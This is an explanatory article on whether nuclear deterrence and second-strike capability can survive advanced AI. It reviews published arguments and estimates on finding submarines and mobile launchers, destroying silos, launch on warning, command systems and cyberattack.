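# Arguments that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI

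## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of dissuading another state from an attack or other hostile act by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat does not deter a state that can remove it by striking first. Strategists therefore care less about the size of an arsenal than about second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two states both have this capability, each can devastate the other no matter who strikes first. This condition is usually called mutual assured destruction, or more plainly, mutual vulnerability. It would end with a disarming first strike, often called a "splendid first strike" in the literature, which destroys or disables all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

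Analysts have announced the end of mutual vulnerability before. In 2006, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in Foreign Affairs that a growing American arsenal, a decaying Russian one and a small Chinese one had opened an era of US nuclear primacy. The newer version of the claim rests on AI. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani replied to it in the same magazine with *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani is a lawyer who worked on technology and national security at the White House. They think deterrence will probably hold, and they defended that view at length in March 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that writes a good deal about AI risk.

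### What an attacker would have to destroy

States keep long-range nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Rivals know where missile silos are, so the missiles inside rely on heavy concrete for protection or on launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Ballistic-missile submarines survive by staying hidden at sea. Bombers are easy targets on the runway, so they have to take off in time. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large trucks that carry and fire nuclear missiles and survive by moving and hiding. The United States has none because, in Winter-Levy's account, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles driving around their cities.

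Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda estimate these forces each year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The table uses their estimates from *World nuclear forces* (2026). The split between Russian silos and trucks comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The table counts only land-based intercontinental missiles.

| State | Silo launchers | Mobile launchers | Ballistic-missile submarines | Nuclear bombers | Warheads in stockpile |
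|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | 0 | 14 | 65 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 126 | 198 | 13 | 60 | 4,400 |
| China | 343 | 132 | 6 | 20 | 620 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 225 |

An attacker would have to disarm each of these states differently. The United States keeps about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed strategic warheads on submarines, so a new way of finding submarines would hurt the country much more than it would hurt China. An American submarine carries about 90 warheads on average, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia's mobile launchers can carry about half the warheads of its land-based missile force.

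Britain is the extreme case because it normally has one submarine at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. An attacker that sank that submarine and struck the others in port would destroy every weapon Britain could fire. Britain's plan to buy 12 nuclear-capable F-35A aircraft does little to change this, because the bombs stay in American custody under NATO's sharing arrangement.

Launcher counts don't show that China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda think that perhaps 34 were deployed in January 2026, and they call even that number very uncertain. Even a well-hidden missile truck can't be used to retaliate until a warhead reaches it, so in a surprise attack China's ability to respond would depend on its storage sites and roads as well as on its camouflage.

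### The claim and the reply

Winter-Levy and Lalwani set out to answer a claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that had it alone could gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance and control, including over the fate of its rivals. They compare such a state to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They also describe a lesser outcome, "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader is superior in everything short of nuclear war but its rivals' nuclear deterrents still work.

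The stronger idea has many adherents. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, lists it as one of three main schools of expert opinion. The paper calls it the dominance doctrine, the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming strategic superiority over everyone else.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reject the strategic monopoly. (Subnuclear dominance they could largely accept.) Put as premises, their argument runs roughly like this:

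1. Deterrence fails only if an attacker can destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or disable its nuclear command and control, or stop the retaliating missiles with missile defence. Nuclear command and control means the sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order a response.
2. On each of these routes AI runs into physical limits, and into countermeasures that cost the defender little.
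3. An attacker needs near-total success at the first attempt, and it cannot rehearse.
4. Defenders adapt in time.

Therefore mutual vulnerability persists, and a lead in AI does not bring dominance.

The first premise is reasonable but not certain, because an attacker can combine routes. Russia has about 1,600 warheads deployed on ballistic missiles. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a first strike destroys 95% of them and missile defence stops 90% of the rest. The strike leaves 80 warheads, and the defence lets 8 of those through. Neither the strike nor the defence would come close to disarming Russia on its own. Winter-Levy allows for such combinations when he says that a cyberattack on command networks might give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and trucks.

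A second gap in the premise is that whether a leader would find a loss unacceptable is, as Winter-Levy says, a political question, not a technological one. Eight warheads on eight cities would be the worst day in almost any country's history, but deterrence could still fail with all three routes only partly open if the attacker were willing to accept that loss.

Premise 2 makes a physical claim and an economic one. The physical claim is that seawater blocks radar and a bunker under 700 metres of rock can survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, however advanced the attacker is. The economic claim is that a state behind in AI can still afford countermeasures such as netting over roads and dummy launchers, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out require no advanced technology. AI may even help the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial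 Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation for the view that AI will strengthen deception and add to the fog of war.

The claim about money is the more vulnerable of the two because it depends on both sides' costs. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 article in AI Frontiers, starts from the present cost-exchange ratio in missile defence, in which each dollar one side spends on missiles forces the other to spend ten dollars on interceptors. It argues that if the leading state automated most of its design and production, it might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. The retaliating side would then lose its economic advantage, although the physical limits would remain.

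Premise 3 depends little on the defender's own skill with AI. An attacker cannot realistically rehearse an operation against every submarine, truck and silo at once, because a rehearsal against the real targets would look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty, and asks whether the president would believe it and whether he would risk the country on it.

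### Adaptation and the authors' reservation

History gives the fourth premise some support. In 2006 Lieber and Press described China's arsenal as small and likely to stay small. China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and it is developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important reason all nine nuclear states are modernising may be to keep a secure second-strike capability as their rivals' offences and defences improve. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, similarly argues that AI will speed up the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them without ending it, and that any lead may be brief and hard to measure.

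Still, the Chinese build-up took most of two decades, and Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule. States do adapt, but too slowly to reassure anyone who expects AI capabilities to jump within months.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main reservation is that AI might advance very quickly. In their essay, they accept that AI research could become fully automated and cause a sudden rise in capabilities, and that the resulting systems might threaten deterrence in ways nobody can yet predict. On the podcast, Winter-Levy compared how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened states respond. If the first is faster, there is a window of vulnerability, a period in which an attacker has a new capability that the defender cannot yet counter. Lalwani said that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus on the nuclear deterrence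 question".

Some breakthroughs would also be easier to miss than others. Rivals can see a state lining the ocean with sensors or building a continental missile defence, but they may not notice that it has become much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. They would then not know there was anything to respond to.

If premise 4 fails, the physical limits and the impossibility of rehearsal still hold, but most of the cheap countermeasures in premise 2 are lost, because a decoy protects nothing until someone builds it. Winter-Levy answers that the attacker would also be slow. Its armed forces would have to test the new system, rewrite their plans and persuade a leader to gamble, all of which would take longer than the technical breakthrough. This is plausible, but it replaces a claim about defenders with a claim about attackers, and Winter-Levy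 calls the length of the delay unknowable.

The two authors also distinguish the survival of deterrence from safety. A state that fears for its forces may build more warheads, drive its launchers faster or let junior officers decide when to fire. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an accident or an arms race.

### What surviving deterrence would limit

Even if the four premises hold, the last step, from mutual vulnerability to the absence of dominance, needs its own argument. Winter-Levy takes it from Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, two classic theorists of deterrence. On their account, disputes between nuclear states are settled by the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run more risk of escalation, rather than by which has the stronger economy or the larger army. This limits coercion, because a state that threatens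 a nuclear rival's territory or the survival of its regime is threatening exactly what the rival might use its weapons to protect.

As evidence, the essay notes that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and nearly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington still struggles to get either government to do what it wants. (On the podcast, Winter-Levy gave the 1,000-fold figure for the United States and South Korea together.) The essay argues that this difficulty would remain even if AI multiplied American wealth again.

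North Korea is a weaker example of second-strike deterrence than it looks. According to *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Russia and China have secure second-strike forces but North Korea does not, because its arsenal is very small and highly vulnerable. So second-strike capability in the strict sense cannot be what restrains the United States there. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained US foreign policy, holds that North Korea's arsenal has deterred the United States anyway. If so, the case supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument more than they claim, because even a doubtful chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack.

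But North Korea was already resisting American pressure before it first tested a bomb in 2006. The paper also cites Vietnam and the Taliban, neither of which had nuclear weapons, as opponents that a far richer United States failed to subdue. These examples show that wealth is a poor tool for making other governments obey, but not how much of the resistance comes from nuclear weapons. Russia is the better example, given the size of its forces and the care that both Moscow and NATO have taken to avoid fighting each other directly.

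Nuclear deterrence works only when the stakes are high enough to make a nuclear threat believable, which leaves room for a great deal of conflict. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low. By the same logic, a country that led in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could win one proxy war after another. They think that if that country were China, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would lose "the power to police the globe" and probably could not deter Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

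### Winning without touching the arsenal

A more radical objection is that an AI leader might not need to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could make a long series of demands, each too minor to be worth a nuclear war, such as a disputed reef one year, a trade concession the next, and later a change of government in a client state. It could use AI to persuade the rival's officials and public that resistance was hopeless. Or it could outgrow the rival and wait for economic strain to weaken it. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, after decades of arms competition with a richer opponent, even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads and an intact second-strike capability.

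Luisa Rodriguez put a version of this to the two authors in an interview for 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy granted that new forms of competition might "route around nuclear weapons", but he doubted they would achieve much on any issue a rival cared about deeply. States have long tried sanctions, propaganda and cyber operations against nuclear-armed opponents, and he called the record "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

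The reply is a good one against large demands. It also has some force against small ones, because the leader cannot know in advance which concession a frightened government will refuse whatever the consequences. A rival with capable AI advisers of its own might also see through the persuasion. However, the historical record covers only what human officials achieved. It includes enormous gaps in wealth, as the North Korean figures show, but no large gap in the ability to persuade, so it provides little evidence about that part of the objection. The Soviet case raises another problem, because nobody had to demand the dissolution of the Soviet Union and there was therefore no demand for its arsenal to deter.

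The premises therefore support the conclusion that an AI leader could not safely use force, or the threat of force, to take what a nuclear rival values most. This is narrower than the claim that an AI lead does not bring dominance, because the leader might still end up far ahead of a rival that weakened or conceded a little at a time.

Goldstein and Salib reach a related conclusion without deciding whether deterrence will survive. They argue that the winner of the race to build AGI will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence stays intact, and that if AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger, whoever wins. The danger comes mostly from what threatened states would do before deterrence broke. They might spread launch authority to more people, or install "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state might threaten to detonate a hidden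 stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

The qualifications about proxy wars and slow pressure also apply to the first half of the dilemma. The second half assumes that states will see the threat coming, because only then can they take desperate precautions. A leading state that disarmed its rivals by surprise would face few such precautions, and Goldstein and Salib accept that it could then "dictate terms to the rest of the world". So their case that the race has no real winner is weakest if capabilities jump suddenly and unnoticed, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not rule out.

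## Whether AI could find every submarine and mobile launcher

Silos can't move, so the hardest targets for an attacker to find are ballistic-missile submarines at sea and mobile launchers on the road. Seawater and background noise limit the search however good the attacker's software is, but decoys, camouflage and dispersal limit it only if the defender has them in place.

### Why submarines are hard to find

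Seawater absorbs radio waves, including radar, within a short distance. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale, 2026), which makes a long case for the attacker, notes that a submarine has to come within tens of metres of the surface to receive even very-low-frequency radio from its own side. Light travels a little further. Sound, especially at low frequencies, can travel many kilometres, and a submarine's machinery and propeller unavoidably make some.

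Submarines make little noise, though. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese study of how far away American equipment could detect the sound of Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide. A ship towing a string of microphones would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, and a large array on the seabed would detect it at 5 to 63 km. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick takes as a sign of how hard such vessels are to detect even at close range.

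Sonar software classifies sounds as submarines or sea noise thousands or millions of times an hour. Because submarines are rare, almost all of these sounds are noise, and a setting sensitive enough to catch every faint target overwhelms operators with false alarms.

Stefanick models a search under assumptions that favour the hunter. Five missile submarines patrol separate areas totalling 3 million square km, roughly the size of the protected home waters, or "bastions", that Russia and China each use. Ten American attack submarines, which are built to hunt other vessels, already know which area each target is in. They detect everything within 10 km, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance. The search would take 63 days if the targets stayed still, but they move, and some enter water the hunters have already searched. After 60 days, the hunters have about a 10% chance of having found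 all five. After 180 days, that chance is 77%, and the chance of having found any particular submarine is 95%.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much better sonar would help, because search time is inversely proportional to detection range. At a range of 10 km, the hunters would need around 290 days for a 95% chance of finding all five submarines. If AI somehow made the range ten times longer, they would still need about a month, and they would have to keep trailing each submarine they found until they found the last one. American submarines are even harder to find, since they patrol tens of millions of square km of open ocean.

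### What AI adds to the search

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (International Security, 2026), Sanchez assesses the main technologies in this debate: quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI applied to passive sonar (sonar that listens without emitting sound) improves detection. Sanchez calls this gain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

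Stefanick reaches the same conclusion from the technical literature. Neural networks can classify underwater sounds better than older software when they have enough training data, and they work best when combined with models of ocean physics. But they perform worse when the signal is faint compared with the noise, and a slow, deep submarine produces only a faint signal. When false alarms are dense enough, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power, because false tracks look just like real ones.

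AI could also combine readings from many weak sensors. Software that merges the raw data before deciding whether a target is present can detect fainter targets than software that decides for each sensor separately and then combines the results. But this requires the sensors to send large volumes of data over links that a defender can jam or cut.

Underwater drones have a similar problem. Better AI would let them steer themselves, but they would still run out of energy long before a nuclear submarine did, so each drone would have to pass the pursuit to another at an unpredictable location. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal each other over 10 km, which he considers generous. Covering 10 million square km would then take about 100,000 drones on station, plus more in transit and under repair. A state with very cheap automated factories might build that many, but it would have trouble doing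 so unnoticed, and the submarine could probably hear the drones' signals.

The defender can use the same equipment more easily. Sensors near its own coast can run on shore power, use loud active sonar and collect years of data on local noise. The longer a foreign attack submarine searches a bastion, the more likely it is to pass one of these sensors.

### The case for transparent oceans

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a later period. They put the probability that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80%, or 88% if submarine designers make no progress in avoiding detection. They imagine a dense network of satellites, aircraft, drones and seabed sensors that looks for sound, magnetism, wakes, heat, radiation, and chemical and biological traces.

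The percentages are less reliable than they look. The team held a workshop, split the question into ten contributing issues such as batteries and underwater communication, and judged how strongly progress on one would drive progress on another. It rated every one of these links at either 75% or 90%, then used software to combine the ratings with opinions drawn from published papers. A single think-tank report from 2015 supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues, so the inputs were far from independent. The study also defines a transparent ocean as one in which sensors may detect large objects such as submarines. An attacker needs much more than that, because it has to track all the submarines at once while the defender jams its sensors and deploys decoys.

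Still, the study makes a fair point about timing. Stefanick looks about 20 years ahead and Bradbury and colleagues about 30, so both could be right. But the later date would not be very reassuring if AI compressed 30 years of research into five.

Pimpale's argument depends on AI speeding up development in that way. Satellite radar can detect a submarine indirectly, from the faint disturbance its wake leaves on the surface, even at night and through cloud. A satellite laser can reach a hull within about 200 metres of the surface, and China is working on one that reaches 500 metres. Pimpale estimates that if AI automated enough of the design and production work, a leading state could locate nearly all of a rival's submarines within two to four years, whereas a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven.

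The two sides agree on most of the physics:

| Method | Limit that both Stefanick and Pimpale accept |
|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Ocean noise sets a floor, and submarines have become much quieter |
| Satellite radar | It sees only surface effects, which fade when a submarine goes slow and deep |
| Satellite laser | Cloud blocks it, and water weakens it with depth |
| Magnetic sensors | The signal falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the range takes eight times the sensitivity |

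Pimpale adds that neither radar nor laser satellites can see under sea ice, and grants that no single technology is decisive. Several together might be enough, and an attacker could wait for a clear day, but the wait could be long. If each of five submarines had a 50% chance of clear sky overhead, independently of the others, all five would be under clear sky about 3% of the time, and even then they would all be visible only if none was too deep. Average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50% and nearly 80%. Stefanick adds that any object about 10 metres across would give a laser satellite a false contact, so decoys would be easy to make.

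He also expects rivals to notice a network this large and prepare for it. Pimpale suggests hiding radar in an ordinary communications constellation such as Starlink, but acknowledges that today's Starlink satellites cannot emit the powerful pulses radar needs.

Neutrinos are the one signal that seawater does not block. A submarine's reactor emits enormous numbers of them, and no shielding stops them, but they pass through detectors almost as easily. Pimpale is somewhat optimistic about this method because physicists recently detected reactor neutrinos with only 3 kg of material. However, that detector sat about 20 metres from a power station's reactor, and the flux at 20 km would be a million times weaker. The physics is worth watching, but it does not yet give an attacker a usable way to find submarines.

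### Finding missile trucks

The ocean hides submarines, but mobile launchers survive because an attacker's information about their location goes out of date. If a satellite sees a launcher that can drive at 60 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere within a circle of about 2,800 square km after 30 minutes, and about 11,300 square km after an hour. Doubling either the speed or the delay quadruples the area.

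Roads and terrain greatly reduce these figures. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated that China's DF-31 launcher weighs nearly 56 tonnes with its missile, so he assumed it would stay on standard roads. China then had about 0.17 km of road per square km of land. A 100-kiloton warhead can destroy a launcher within about 2.9 km, so it covers about 5.75 km of road. The first two rows of the table follow Li's cases, in which a missile from an American submarine arrives after 14 minutes. The other rows apply his method to the 60 km/h example.

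| Speed | Time since last sighting | Area of circle (square km) | Road inside it (km) | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 14 minutes | 70 | 12 | 2 |
| 40 km/h | 14 minutes | 270 | 47 | 8 |
| 60 km/h | 30 minutes | 2,800 | 480 | 84 |
| 60 km/h | 1 hour | 11,300 | 1,900 | 330 |

On a very dense road network, Li's estimate at 40 km/h rises to 16 warheads per launcher. He concluded that mobility would not save a force of about 20 launchers if the United States knew where they all were when it fired, because it could spare several hundred warheads. China now has 132 launchers for intercontinental missiles. At 2 to 16 warheads each, destroying them would take about 260 to 2,100 warheads, and the United States has only about 1,670 strategic warheads deployed for all purposes. China's build-up has therefore made mobility more useful than it was in 2007, although the United States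 still has enough warheads for the attack if the launchers move at the lower speed.

The attacker's best way to keep track of mobile launchers is to watch them continuously, so that the area they could be in never grows. Li assessed a proposed American system of 21 radar satellites and found it easy to evade. The radar detects vehicles by their motion towards or away from the satellite, so it briefly loses a truck that turns a corner, and at a busy junction it may be unable to tell which vehicle is the truck afterwards. It has about a one-in-four chance of seeing a truck on a road beside a row of three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees. If a flat-sided metal cover cut the truck's radar reflection to a fiftieth, the attacker would need about 200 satellites instead of 21.

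That number no longer seems absurd, since companies now operate constellations of thousands of satellites. MacDonald (2021), in the MIT doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek*, simulated many possible radar constellations and modelled attacks on a strong and a weaker nuclear rival. He found that tracking would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total, and that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat it.

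AI could lower that price, as the next section discusses. It could also help an attacker guess which truck came out of the junction. Extra satellites would see past some buildings and hills, but they wouldn't help much under a closed tree canopy or in a tunnel. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI image analysis could find most dispersed launchers, but accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. An attacker who found only most of the launchers would still depend on missile defence against the rest.

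### Decoys and the limits of computation

Edward Geist expects AI to help those hiding nuclear weapons as well as those searching for them. In a 2019 article that Stefanick cites, he and Marjory Blumenthal suggested that deception might be the "killer app" of military AI. Software that can generate convincing pictures and voices can also generate false radio traffic or submarine noise, and searchers lose time on each fake.

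Stefanick agrees about the direction of the effect but expects it to be modest, because good decoys don't need AI. A navy can record one of its own submarines and play the sound through an underwater speaker. At a distance, shallow water filters out the high-frequency detail that would reveal the sound as a recording. Russia is developing a large underwater drone, the Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 km. Dummy missile trucks are even simpler than submarine decoys.

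Geist also claims that some of the seeker's problems are computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them exactly becomes impractical as they get larger. Several standard results in complexity theory would support him. Matching sensor reports to moving targets across three or more scans is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Planning a search with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still. Coordinating several searchers who each see only part of the picture is NEXP-complete, and mathematicians have proved that no efficient algorithm solves every case.

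In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof was machine-checked. All three hardness results still hold, because none of them assumed the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. Many more precise estimates of how quickly such problems get harder did assume the hypothesis, so an argument that used those estimates would need new grounds.

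Even so, intractability protects a submarine less than it seems to, because the results concern exact solutions in the worst case, and real tracking systems use approximations that often work well. Stefanick's point about false alarms is stronger because it concerns missing information. A faster algorithm cannot tell a submarine from a decoy when the data contain nothing to distinguish them.

### The Cold War record

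The Cold War record is the best reason to distrust this confidence. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better than most people believed at the time. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled of the submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". American attack submarines waited near Soviet ports and followed the missile submarines out, so they didn't need the random search in Stefanick's example.

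Stefanick accepts this history but doubts that anyone can repeat it. The Americans could follow Soviet submarines because their own were far quieter, and he thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. It also had about 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Defenders can search the water behind a departing submarine for anything following it. In 2018 a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer told Congress that the navy could not count on finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun.

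This is a good answer on submarine noise. But Sanchez and Stefanick can assess only public information, so the answer does less to address the wider worry that public experts were wrong about a secret capability once and could be wrong again.

The worry is greater for mobile missiles. Li and MacDonald mainly test radar, whereas a real attacker would also use spies, intercepted communications and photographs of maintenance depots. Li accepts that such sources could reveal a launcher's position. He proposes moving it again in bad weather to a new hiding place, which works as long as the attacker does not also learn about the move. AI seems likely to help the attacker most by combining fragments of information from these sources.

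### Forces at base in peacetime

A surprise attacker might need to find only a handful of submarines, because the positions of all other targets would already be known. Pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, that bombers sit on known airfields, and that most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. Stefanick's optimism applies only to submarines that have left port, since he assumes that satellites can see the rest.

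The usual reply is that states disperse their forces when a crisis begins. Dispersal protects those forces only if there is a crisis or the defender notices the attacker's preparations. Pimpale thinks the defender might well notice, because the attacker would need months of work across several military services and would have to move submarines close to the defender's coast. After a single leak, the defender could move its truck-mounted launchers into the forest and its submarines out to sea. Pimpale calls this coordination problem by far the biggest uncertainty in the opening phase of such an attack.

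The last few submarines and mobile launchers are also the hardest to find. An attacker that missed a single American submarine, with its 90 or so warheads, would face a devastating response unless it could block the launch order or shoot down the missiles.

A worried defender can also adapt without new technology, by keeping more submarines at sea or some launchers away from their garrisons. Li recommended that China occasionally move a few missiles to new hiding places in peacetime, with the warheads stored separately for safety. This would spare China a sudden dispersal that a rival might mistake for preparations to attack, but the warheads would still have to be delivered to the missiles after a first strike.

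## Whether AI could defeat hardened silos, command systems and retaliating missiles

Unlike submarines, silos are all in known locations, so an attacker only has to destroy them. They are the weakest part of the case that deterrence will survive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani defend submarines and mobile launchers at length but mention silos only in passing, mostly as more targets that an attacker would have to hit at the same time.

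### Why accuracy defeats concrete

A silo's concrete and steel protect the missile from the blast of a near miss. Engineers rate silos by the pressure they can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). Ordinary houses collapse at about 5 psi. Leitenberg explains in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that a moderately accurate missile could threaten a Soviet silo built for 300 psi, but probably could not if the Soviets strengthened the silo to 2,000 psi.

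Greater accuracy weakens this protection more than greater explosive power does. The distance at which a warhead produces a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Lieber and Press's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017) estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, because missile guidance improved and submarines could determine their own position more accurately.

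According to a review of their work from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the remaining failures would all come from missiles breaking down, since none would miss. Misses also used to protect silos from follow-up shots, because a warhead exploding off target can wreck others arriving behind it. Without misses, an attacker can aim several warheads at each silo. The table applies the 90% figure to China's 343 silos, assuming that warheads fail independently.

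| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 343 | 34 | almost zero |
| 2 | 686 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,029 | 0.3 | 71% |
| 4 | 1,372 | 0.03 | 97% |

Assuming that missiles fail independently favours the attacker, since a design fault shared by all its missiles could ruin the whole strike. Even so, silos can't guarantee retaliation by themselves. AI has had little to do with this vulnerability, and it can't much improve missiles that already hit their targets. But it might make a strike easier to contemplate. Pimpale expects guidance errors to shrink until very small warheads are enough to destroy silos, which could cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

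Silos still use up the attacker's weapons. Aiming three warheads at each Chinese silo would take 1,029 of the roughly 1,670 strategic warheads the United States has deployed, leaving about 640 for mobile launchers, submarine ports, airfields and Russia. The US Air Force evidently still values silos, since it may buy land for 120 new ones (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). According to AI Frontiers, silo missiles also react faster than any other nuclear force and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt. Those qualities matter most if the missiles launch before the attack arrives.

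### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning makes silo hardness irrelevant, because the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. The Congressional Research Service (1981) already listed it among nine proposals for dealing with the vulnerability of land-based missiles. Others included deciding that the missiles weren't vulnerable and moving them between many shelters to hide their location.

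A missile fired from one continent at another takes almost 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves leaders a little time to decide how to respond. Pimpale argues that an attacker could remove that time by firing from submarines near the defender's coast. Those missiles could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. But such a missile covers only about 2,000 km in 10 minutes, so the submarines would have to come close enough to risk discovery, and the silos furthest inland would get the longest warning. The attacker would also have to assume that the defender had not already decided to fire on more ambiguous evidence.

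That last possibility also makes launch on warning dangerous. In *'Launch On Warning'*, Schaefer described several computer errors in the American warning system that nearly started a chain of events leading to nuclear war. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that people who are frightened and short of time tend to trust machines too much. Even AI that improves detection could therefore produce false confidence.

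Better hardware should help the defender somewhat. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect large constellations in low orbit to replace the few early-warning and communications satellites that states now keep in high orbit. Hundreds of small satellites would be much harder to disable than a handful of large ones. Good sensors can help leaders confirm an attack sooner, but leaders would still have less than 10 minutes to respond to a missile with a 10-minute flight time.

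### Cutting the order to retaliate

An attacker might instead leave some weapons intact and stop anyone from ordering their use. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that US nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems. They include infrared satellites, ground radars, detectors of nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command centres. Many of these systems do different jobs, so they do not provide 150 ways to send an order.

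Redundancy helps less if the backups can fail together. Suppose a launch order could travel by ten independent routes and an attacker had a 95% chance of blocking each. The attacker would still have only about a 60% chance of blocking all ten. But if the routes shared the same software, a single flaw might let the attacker block them all. It therefore matters that, according to Winter-Levy, states run separate systems on different frequencies and with different software.

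AI can't do much about a command bunker under 700 metres of rock, because the difficulty is destroying it rather than finding it. Airborne command posts rely on movement and on the curvature of the Earth, which hides an aircraft flying at 10 km from any ground radar more than about 400 km away. The curvature gives less protection against radar satellites, which look down on the aircraft. A state with a very large constellation might track them, although it would still have to reach them in time.

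Some states have also arranged for retaliation after their leaders are dead. A British submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may or may not tell him to fire. Russia's Perimeter system, which dates from the Cold War, was meant to retaliate automatically if it detected that the national leadership was gone. Under such arrangements, killing the leadership could trigger the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

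Neither arrangement saves weapons that the attacker has already destroyed. The British letter is useless if the one submarine on patrol has been sunk, and Perimeter depends on its own sensors and communication links. China might suffer most from losing its communications, because it would need them to have its stored warheads moved to its missiles. Goldstein and Salib point out that in the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch, so an assassination could cause a dangerous pause while officials established who was in charge.

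### Cyberattack

Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. He gives three reasons to doubt it would work. States protect these networks better than almost any others and keep several separate ones. The attacker would probably need lasting access, which the defender might discover and treat as the start of a war. The attacker also could not test its tools on the real networks, only on a model built from what it had learned about them.

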